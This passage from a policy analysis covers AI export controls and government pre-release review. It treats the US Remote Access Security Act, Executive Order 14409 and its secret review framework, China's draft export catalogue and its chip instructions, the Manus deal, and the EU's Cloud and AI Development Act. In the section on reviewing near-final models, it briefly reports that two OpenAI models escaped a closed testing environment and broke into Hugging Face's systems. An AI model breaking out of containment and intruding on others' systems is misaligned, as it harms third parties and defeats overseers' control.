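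The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, a tracking page last updated in June, shows no action after 13 January. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Mayer Brown reads the bill as a legislative judgement that BIS needs more authority to reach remote access, while Lutnick seems to have assumed that he already had it. Mayer Brown's inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because courts usually give little weight to bills Congress has not enacted, and legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power that may already exist. The Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says only that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access. Still, supporters did not treat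 the June order as settling the matter. On 25 June, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) still described a "dangerous loophole". A day later, two House members introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, to deal with rented chips, as IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports.

BIS's November restriction on rented computing is stronger evidence, because it did not call the customer's login an export. BIS may have chosen to control chips because they are easier to police. But if it believed in June that remote access was already an export, it could have used that simpler rule in November.

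Passing the bill might not legalise an order like the one of 12 June. The House version has a broad definition of remote access, which could cover a foreigner using Fable over the internet if Fable counts as an item. The Senate version is narrower. According to PRIA's *Remote Access Security Act*, it covers foreign actors who use rented cloud infrastructure to reach technology on the Commerce Control List. A Chinese company training a model on rented Nvidia chips would fit that description. The Toronto developer probably would not, because she buys answers from Anthropic, not infrastructure, and the control list no longer has an entry for model weights.

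## The unpublished US framework for reviewing new models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic. The order takes a gentler approach than the letter. Developers can volunteer a powerful model for government examination before release, and officials help choose who uses it first. The order is public, but the White House has not published the framework document that puts it into practice.

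### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes "such a determination", which most naturally refers to the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the agency that protects civilian government networks. The order does not separately specify who applies the threshold to a particular model, but the NSA is the obvious candidate because, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes, it runs the benchmarking. The firm considers it significant that an intelligence agency was chosen to lead the evaluation of commercial AI. The Commerce Department has only a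 consulting role here.

The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at finding software flaws would not meet it.

Section 3 also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
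- work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a period before public release (for example, Forlini (2026), *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else does, so a developer that follows the text exactly could keep a finished model from the public for much longer than a month. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

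The head start is meant to help defenders. If a hospital or water utility can use a new model to find and repair flaws in its systems, attackers who get the model later will find fewer. Another section of the order asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate.

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, though it does not require anyone to publish the framework either.

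The clause disclaiming mandatory licensing applies only to section 3. It doesn't stop an agency from requiring a licence under another law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce could therefore use its export powers against Anthropic on 12 June without contradicting the order's text.

### GPT-5.6

The White House had tried to influence who received a model before the order. In the spring it opposed Anthropic's plan to offer a preview of Mythos to another 70 organisations, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

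On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, quotes the company's explanation that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and was limiting the release "at their request". OpenAI had also told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

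On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and the model came out the next day. The government's request had delayed the release by 13 days.

Officials made that request five weeks before the deadline for the framework. They cited no legal power publicly, and they did not need one to make a voluntary request. But the order does not provide for government approval of a release. It lets officials examine the model and help decide who uses it early, and leaves the date of general release to the developer. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a commentary written while the public was still waiting for both Fable and GPT-5.6, called the arrangement an "ad hoc licensing regime".

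Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model as well, and announced this on 21 July.

### The meeting of 4 August

In early July, officials were negotiating with AI companies over benchmarks, timelines and who would get access, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. On 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been "complete by the deadline" of 1 August, but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)).

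The next day, White House staff went through the document with companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia sent people. Accounts differ on how many others did. Forlini's sources mention a variety of smaller companies, while a source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, that only a handful of companies attended the discussion of the framework. Both may be right, since Axios refers to several meetings that day.

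Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. A month later, companies were "essentially relying on memory" of the rules, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that officials also told the companies they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework but would not publish it.

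### What the framework reportedly contains

Almost everything known about the contents comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them afterwards.

According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the document defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios in September that the definition amounts to the government telling companies they will know a frontier model when they make one. The definition may be loose because the actual threshold is classified and officials wanted a document they could show to company staff without security clearances.

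During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single agency in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That way the government tests roughly what the public will get, but the developer has less time to fix any problems the government finds.

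Reviewing near-final models also does not address a developer's own use of a model before that stage. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. A review in the last month before launch would have come too late to prevent this. Axios reports that the framework also has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

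Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but it is unclear whose employees this means. Nolan takes it to mean that a company's own staff might lose access to their model while the government evaluates it, which would be a serious burden on a lab that uses its newest model to write code. But the order makes the government's access subject to rules on insider risk and nondisclosure, so the limit may instead apply to federal employees.

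### Open models

The framework leaves out open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Axios adds that the document expressly says nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. The executive order does not distinguish between open and closed models, so the exemption does not come from there.

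Exempting open models is strange if the aim is to catch dangerous abilities before release. Checking beforehand matters most for these models, because nobody can recall published weights. The best argument for the exemption is that open models were less capable than the leading closed ones, and so less urgent to review.

Many of the strongest open models are also Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to volunteer. In the Axios article *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. A source familiar with the discussions adds that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese companies don't care about. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution instead concluded from the exemption that the administration seems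 more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

On 5 August, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials were thinking about ending the exemption.

### Unclassified in August, withheld in October

In August the White House official told Axios that the administration was not "going to broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified. This implied that the framework was unclassified but that officials preferred to keep it private.

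The government has since taken a different position in court. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the reply. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it partly under the Act's national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information.

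So either somebody classified the document after August, or the official was speaking imprecisely. The second possibility is awkward for the government because it had circulated a draft to companies and taken their edits. The government also relies on a 2015 statute on sharing cybersecurity information and on the privilege for internal deliberations, neither of which requires the document to be classified. No court seems to have ruled on any of these grounds by early November.

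The index lists 28 messages to AI labs, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The first is from the day before OpenAI's limited release. Officials were therefore clearing partners more than a month before the framework was finished, and were still doing so six weeks after the meeting with companies. The last date may only reflect when the agencies searched their files, so it does not show that the practice stopped in September.

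The government says it derived the lists of partners from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. This suggests that the lab proposes customers and the government tells it which of them may have access.

The text was still unpublished on 6 October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two senators had asked about the industry's influence on it. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. An earlier release of 132 pages to Protect Democracy had revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

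On the six points of disclosure, the threshold, the framework and the choice of partners come out differently:

| | Threshold for covered models | Framework document | Choice of trusted partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Public, in the order | Public, through a White House official | Public, through OpenAI and the court index |
| Text | Classified | Withheld | All 28 messages withheld |
| Legal authority | The order | The order; the record on legal authority withheld | The order; none cited in public for the GPT-5.6 request |
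| Criteria | Classified, but shared with some developers | Vague terms, known from press reports | Not public |
| Factual grounds | General concern about cyber capabilities | The same | No explanation published for GPT-5.6 |
| Exempted parties | None named | Open models, according to press reports | Names withheld as confidential customer information |

The public knows less here than it did about the June order after four days, when it could at least read the letter.

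### Licensing in all but name

Critics say the government now licenses frontier models while denying it. The Center for American Progress makes this argument at greatest length. It concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that the steps add up to one, because the government sets standards for the models and decides who gets them early and when the public may have them. It warns that officials could use these powers to secretly give one party's national committee early access before an election and deny it to the other, or to hold back one company's model while a favoured competitor released its own. It does not allege that either has happened.

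Criticism also comes from outside the left. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, who calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

A developer that declines to take part breaks no law, but the government could use other powers against it. Commerce could send it an "is informed" letter like the one Anthropic received, which carried criminal penalties. The Defense Department could treat it as an unreliable supplier, as it has treated Anthropic since February in a dispute over military contracts. A legal briefing on Mondaq also cites reputational harm and concludes that participation may be close to mandatory in practice. If an unreviewed model were later used in a serious attack, its developer would have to explain to its customers, and probably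 to a jury, why it had declined the review.

The June order is the critics' main example, but it supports them less clearly than they suggest. By its own account, Anthropic had already gone through joint testing with the government and resisted a later request to withdraw the model. The lesson for other developers was that taking part would not protect them if they then refused another request. That may give them a stronger reason to comply than a penalty for declining the review would have, because the risk has no obvious limit.

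Two weeks later OpenAI received a request to restrict GPT-5.6 and agreed to it. The Center for American Progress considers it "certain" that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. It probably had, and Altman's use of the phrase "bad news" suggests that the company would have preferred not to restrict the model. But OpenAI described the limited release as part of its ongoing engagement with the government, and it may have had its own reasons to agree, such as giving defenders access first or staying on good terms with a large customer. No public evidence shows that anyone threatened it.

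The administration replies that participation is voluntary and that the order authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. This is in the order itself, and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) repeats it. On this view, the government examines models that companies choose to show it and gives advice they can ignore, but it does not approve models.

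This view has some merit. Developers helped draft the framework, the final order cut the proposed access period from 90 days to 30, and an entire class of models is exempt. The president would need a statute to make developers delay a release, but not to let agencies examine a model that its developer offers to show them. This also answers Protect Democracy's complaint that the government set up the process "without any legislation or legal authority of any kind".

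The reply fits the order's text better than it fits what officials have done. Lutnick used the word "approve" about Fable 5, and the index describes trusted partners as "cleared". If the government only gave advice, it would not need to clear anyone, and OpenAI would not have needed permission in July. The critics' case is strongest on early access, where 28 messages support it. On general release, it rests mainly on Fable and GPT-5.6.

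Calling the arrangement "licensing" overstates the procedural protections it gives developers. A company that applies for an export licence can read the review policy, expect a decision within a set period and appeal a refusal. A developer waiting for the White House to be satisfied can do none of this, and it has no decision to challenge because nobody has formally refused it anything. When such a request legally becomes coercion is a separate question.

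### What smaller developers lose

Suppose a small company trains a closed model that turns out to be very good at finding software flaws. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the company could have compared the number of operations used in training with a published threshold. Now it can't tell whether its model is covered, because the threshold is classified and the framework's definition is vague even to people who have read it.

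The order lets the company ask the government, but in September sources told Axios that it was still unclear how a developer should do so or who would review the model. The company would have to hand over the model, its most valuable asset, without seeing the terms on confidentiality and intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on those terms in draft.

A small developer could also release its model without asking. If officials then objected, a shutdown like Anthropic's would hurt it far more than it hurt Anthropic, which had other models to sell during the 18 days. A company with one product and a few months of cash might not last that long. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy itself favours the large firms.

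Smaller companies may lose out as customers too. If the government draws its trusted partners from the labs' existing customer lists, a small security firm not on one has no visible way to apply, and a larger competitor may get weeks of early use. Companies that build products on other people's models also have an interest in knowing when those models will be available. Arthur Rothrock, whose company Legion LegalTech had already sued over the June order, gave a sworn declaration supporting Protect Democracy's suit.

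Nolan reports that developers of open models are unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Some worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that they regard as "government-approved". Others see the exemption as an advantage because it leaves fewer obstacles for a company trying to catch up with the leaders. For now, the exemption probably does help developers well behind the frontier.

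Officials told CAISI, Commerce's testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while agencies implement the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Those reports could have given outsiders some idea of what the government looks for.

The secrecy may also defeat the framework's purpose. People in the industry told Semafor they worried that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for review, because those companies know too little about what they would be agreeing to. The government would then see models from the few large labs it already talks to, but could miss a dangerous model from a company it had not briefed.

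## China's published controls and unpublished instructions

China publishes its rules on which AI technology may leave the country, including an October 2026 draft that covers its largest models. It also publishes the rules that keep foreign AI services out of its market. But most of what outsiders know about its restrictions on foreign chips comes from unnamed people talking to reporters.

### Two systems of export control

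The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military and dual-use items. Under the catch-all in Article 12, an exporter needs a licence even for unlisted goods, technology or services if it knows or should know that they may endanger national security and interests, or assist terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. It also needs one if the authorities notify it of such a risk, which lets Beijing do what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does with an "is informed" letter. "National security and interests" is a much looser ground than the specific uses in the American rules.

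China's commerce ministry has used the catch-all publicly, though not for AI. In an October 2025 notice, it cited Article 12 to require licences for unlisted items that an exporter knew would help rare-earth mining or processing abroad (商务部, 2025). It suspended the notice the following month during a trade truce with Washington.

The second system is based on the Foreign Trade Law and a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporting a restricted one requires a licence. When the ministry revised the catalogue in July 2025, it explained that companies can export other technologies freely after registering the contract (商务部, 2025). Dual-use technologies go through the export control system instead.

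The catalogue dates from 2001 and has included AI since 2020, when the ministries restricted the export of technology for personalised recommendations. That gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok, which depends on such technology to choose its videos.

### The draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. They took comments until 15 November.

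The ministries would prohibit the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category of data under Chinese law, and of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. The ban would also cover high-performance AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

For other large models, Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine Nanfengchuang, lists three thresholds. The core technology of a model would be restricted if the model meets any of them:

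- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (individual weights);
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first threshold is the one the United States used for model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule. The third would cover an efficiently trained model that the American rule would have missed, but it is hard to apply because Rong does not say who would do the ranking, and a model could drop out of the top ten when a competitor released a better one.

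Rong finds that Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. In practice the draft would affect ERNIE 5.0 most, because it is a closed model and the ministries exempt technology already public through open release or academic papers.

The ministry also took a position on remote access, which American lawyers were still arguing about after the June order. In an interview carried by CCTV News (央视新闻), *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a spokesperson said the controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Using a restricted model through an API, an app or a website does not count as a transfer. The developer in Toronto could therefore keep sending prompts to ERNIE 5.0, but Baidu would need a licence to supply the model for her employer's own servers in Canada.

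Some exports would qualify for an automatic licence, including future open-weight releases and models that a Chinese company runs on its own cloud abroad. The spokesperson described this as close to releasing the technology as soon as the company reports it. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the outflow, though it is not doing so. This seems right, because an automatic licence places little burden on a developer today but would put every major open release through a system in which the ministry could later start refusing licences.

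### Registration before the rules are final

The ministries imposed one requirement without waiting for comments. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any technology in the draft, and exports already under way must be registered too. The requirement applies when companies transfer ownership of the technology, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, and judge for themselves whether their technology is covered.

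A fourth category covers any other case where the ministry requires registration "by notice or other means". The ministry did not promise to publish such notices, so it could send one to a single company.

On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, said in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then released models openly and licensed them abroad. The account was defending the policy, but the two companies could easily have contradicted a false report. The account also said officials had begun work on the draft in the first half of 2026 and had consulted leading companies. Two lawyers who took part said companies now wanted clearer instructions on how to comply.

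### Meta's purchase of Manus

The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect launched Manus, an AI agent, in early 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for more than $2 billion. Beijing had the deal undone, using a different legal basis from the one it first named.

On 8 January 2026 a commerce ministry spokesman said the ministry would examine whether the purchase complied with the laws on export control, technology trade and outbound investment, all of which concern what leaves China. Unlike the October draft, the catalogue at the time had no entry for AI agents, so it is unclear which technology would have needed a licence.

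In April the government acted under a different law. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, has an office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. That office prohibited the investment and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. Its powers come from the Foreign Investment Law and from measures that took effect in January 2021. Those measures cover foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in China, which is probably how the office could block an American company from buying a Singaporean one. Investment review had a practical advantage over export control because the office could order the parties to reverse a completed deal without identifying a technology that had crossed the border.

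Meta had said that the deal "complied fully with applicable law". By June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order* (2026). Singapore did not object, and a minister said that a company's home government decides whether it may relocate, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it was independent again and warned that some users might lose their data, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

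Beijing has since closed some of the gaps that the Manus case exposed. New State Council rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July, and the October registration requirement expressly covers a change to foreign control. Rong sees the case as an important reason for the changes. A founder planning the same move today would have more warning that Beijing might stop it.

### How registration keeps foreign models out

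China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers most general chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, publishes lists of the services that have registered.

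These rules do not expressly ban foreign models. But providers must keep out content the government prohibits, and under a 2024 technical standard, those building on someone else's model were to use a registered one. No leading American model has appeared on the public lists. The CAC can also have other agencies block a service from abroad that breaks the rules.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China either, so a user in Shanghai could not open an ordinary ChatGPT account even if Beijing dropped its registration requirement.

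### Instructions on Nvidia chips

The CAC did announce one step against Nvidia. On 31 July 2025 it said it had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, the chip that Washington had just allowed back on sale. The press then reported a series of instructions to Chinese buyers:

| Date of report | Outlet | Reported instruction | How recipients reportedly learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
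| August 2025 | Bloomberg | Avoid the H20, especially for government work | Official notices to companies |
| September 2025 | Financial Times | Stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip made for China | The CAC told companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba |
| November 2025 | Reuters | Use only Chinese AI chips in new state-funded data centres | Government guidance |
| January 2026 | Reuters | Do not let the H200 into the country; do not buy it unless necessary | Customs authorities told customs agents; officials summoned companies to meetings |

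The government has not published the text of any of these instructions. The August notices were presumably written, but the January instructions may have been entirely oral. Reuters' sources said officials gave no reasons in January and did not say whether the ban was formal or temporary. About two weeks later, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of H200s for a few large companies.

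The reports rely on unnamed sources, but they come from several outlets and are consistent with Nvidia's tiny H200 sales to China. American conditions also delayed shipments, so the sales figures don't show how much of the shortfall Beijing caused.

China's Foreign Trade Law provides for published catalogues of restricted imports and exports, though it also allows temporary measures outside them. Beijing could have listed the H200 in a catalogue, but an oral instruction was easier to relax for favoured buyers and let officials discourage purchases without announcing a trade restriction during talks with Washington.

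### Reported limits on models and researchers

The October draft is milder than earlier reports had suggested. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked to companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (recalled in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Those talks may have produced undisclosed guidance, but the published draft does not restrict remote access. In August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) warned against reading too much into President Xi's praise for open source, because he also called for security and control in the same speech. The draft includes both support for open source and security controls.

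The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. This was advice, and no published rule imposes a general travel ban on AI researchers.

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had stopped two of Manus' co-founders from leaving China during the review of the Meta deal. China's Exit and Entry Administration Law allows a government department to stop a citizen from leaving if it decides that the departure may endanger national security or interests. The government did not publicly say whether it had used that power.

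### What a company can challenge

A company's right to a review depends on which instrument the government chose. If the commerce ministry refuses a licence for a technology in the catalogue, the exporter can sue in a people's court or ask for administrative reconsideration, in which the ministry reviews its own decision. If the refusal is under the Export Control Law, the exporter can only ask for reconsideration, and the result is final.

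Meta had even less recourse. Under Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law, a lawful security review decision is final, and Chinese courts do not hear cases that a statute leaves to the executive. The government's switch from export law to investment review therefore also ruled out a court case.

Companies told not to buy Nvidia chips would struggle to get a court hearing, because the Supreme People's Court excludes "administrative guidance" from the acts a company can challenge. A buyer could argue that an instruction backed by customs officers is in effect an order, but it would have to prove what officials said in a meeting. It would also be suing regulators whose approval it needs for its next product.

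### Six points for the catalogue and the H200

| | Draft catalogue and registration, October 2026 | H200 instructions, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Public | Known from unnamed sources |
| Text | Public | None published |
| Legal authority | Foreign Trade Law and regulations on technology trade | None cited |
| Criteria | Mostly numerical; the "top ten" ranking is vague | "Unless necessary", with no public definition |
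| Factual grounds | General risks of misuse and loss of control | None given |
| Exempted parties | Categories public; two registered companies named by Yuyuan Tantian | Some approved buyers reported by the press |

On paper, the draft catalogue is more open than the American order of 12 June, because a Chinese developer could read the thresholds and object to them before they became final, while Anthropic learned of its restriction when it took effect. The H200 instructions are less open than the June letter, which cited a legal basis and was eventually published.

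### Containment in the service of self-reliance

Beijing's controls on exports and imports support each other. When officials discourage Tencent from buying Nvidia chips, Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei gain a customer. The draft catalogue would help keep what they learn inside the country by restricting exports of technology for designing AI chips and linking them into large clusters. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who say China once relied on importing technology but now also exports it, so it has more to protect.

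The two aims also conflict. Chinese developers need good chips now, and domestic chips have been slower and scarcer than Nvidia's. This is the most likely reason Beijing allowed some H200s in after telling customs to stop them.

The draft's exceptions show where China still depends on others. Exporters would get automatic licences to have chips made abroad and to supply technology to computing centres that Chinese companies build and run overseas. Without the first exception, Beijing would obstruct its own chip designers whenever they sent a design to a foreign factory. The second may not help much, because the American rule of November 2026 restricts the supply of advanced chips to large centres of this kind.

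## Sovereignty-oriented policy and how it compares with containment

China had been preparing for an American cut-off for years when Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. Most US allies had done much less, because Washington had aimed its earlier controls mainly at China and Russia. The June order applied to British and Russian users alike, so allied governments had to ask how they would keep using AI if Washington cut them off again.

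### How allies reacted

The European Commission replied cautiously. Thomas Regnier, its spokesman for tech sovereignty, told Euronews (2026) that the new models had significant benefits, including for cyber defence, but also raised serious security concerns. He added that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. He objected to the treatment of allies rather than to restrictions as such. The Commission had a reason to be careful, since seven weeks later it would gain its own power to take AI models off the European market.

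Politicians who did not speak for a government were blunter. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, warned that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) quotes both men. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports similar calls from politicians who otherwise agree on little, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands.

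The main policies were older than the order, though. The Commission had proposed a package of laws and strategies on technological sovereignty on 3 June. Canada published its national AI strategy in the same week as the order, promising "new alliances among like-minded countries" so that Canadians would have a choice of AI tools. The shutdown gave these plans an example that voters could understand.

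Developers outside the United States quickly promoted their own models after the order. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026) recounts that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and advertised it as something any business could download and run, regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later. The Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was coincidence, but training a large model takes far longer than a few days, so the order can only have changed when these developers released their models and how they marketed them.

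### Ways to keep access

The Commission's research centre defines digital sovereignty as strategic independence "while remaining open and connected to global networks", according to the European Parliament Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Governments want to be able to carry on if a foreign supplier stops supplying them, though few want to make everything at home. They can pursue this in several ways.

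A state can pay for computing power that it controls. Canada set aside up to C$2 billion for domestic AI computing in 2024. The EU lets AI developers use its public supercomputers and plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. With domestic computing power, a developer in Toronto could run a model on Canadian machines, but she would still need access to a model.

She could get one from a domestic developer, and several governments subsidise such companies. Britain has promised up to £500 million for a unit that backs British AI companies, and Japan's industry ministry has paid for some of Sakana's computing. But these subsidies are far less than what the leading American companies spend.

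Open-weight models are a much cheaper source. Singapore's national model, Rio's model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think all build on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These governments depend on Alibaba for the next version of Qwen but not for the one they already have. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, has advised its customers to use open-weight models so they can "control their fate".

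A government could also negotiate a guarantee of access, such as a promise of notice before any cut-off. This would cost the least, but it would depend on the supplier's willingness to keep the guarantee, which the buyer doubts. In September 2025, Britain and the United States signed a non-binding memorandum called the Technology Prosperity Deal. Within three months, the press reported that Washington had suspended it over unrelated trade disputes.

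Finally, a government can restrict which suppliers public bodies may use. Because these bodies are large customers, this can create a market for domestic companies as well as protect public services. The EU has the most detailed proposal for such a rule.

### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is a proposal. As a regulation, it would bind every member state without national legislation. The Commission bases it on the EU's powers over the internal market and industrial competitiveness. It had little choice of legal basis, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

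Three non-EU companies hold over 70 percent of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there. Nine days before the June order, the Commission published a list of risks that included disruption of services by "unilateral decisions by third-country actors".

Cloud providers would need a grade, called a Union assurance level, to sell to public bodies. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria:

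| Level | Who can qualify | Main protection against a foreign cut-off | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any provider established in the EU, including most foreign-owned ones | Equipment and customer data stay in the EU | The provider itself; the national authority reviews the evidence, except for small firms |
| 2 | The same, with all staff in the EU | A foreign-controlled provider must show that its home state cannot interrupt the service or make it apply an embargo | An independent auditor |
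| 3 | Providers under EU control, or controlled from a country the Commission has approved; staff must be EU citizens | Foreign control is excluded, or limited as at level 2 | An independent auditor |
| 4 | Providers under EU control only | The provider has effective control over all its software | An independent auditor |

To reach level 1, a foreign-controlled provider must also guarantee that its home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before the flaws are known to have been exploited. This would probably exclude Chinese-owned companies, because China has required such reports since 2021. American companies should be able to reach level 1 without much trouble.

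Suppose a public hospital in Lyon keeps its patient records with the European subsidiary of an American cloud company. France would have to assess whether the hospital's work contributes to "the preservation of public order" and, if so, which of the three higher levels it needs. If France chose level 2, the subsidiary would have to show that its American parent could not be made to cut the hospital off. That would be hard, because violating an "is informed" letter can bring criminal penalties, which the parent would have to weigh against whatever its subsidiary had promised a French auditor. The subsidiary might be able to run the service alone, but American software remains under US jurisdiction wherever it is.

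At level 3, an American-owned provider could qualify only if the Commission approved the United States. To be approved, a country must have no measures that compel a provider to disrupt its service or that impede the supply of "state-of-the-art technologies". The Commission wrote these conditions before 12 June, but the United States seems unlikely to meet them now, since Commerce has reserved the right to reimpose the order. Read strictly, the conditions would also be hard for Britain, Japan and Canada to meet, because all three have sanctions laws that bind their own companies. The text makes an exception for measures that are legitimate under EU or national law, and which countries qualify will depend largely on how broadly the Commission interprets it.

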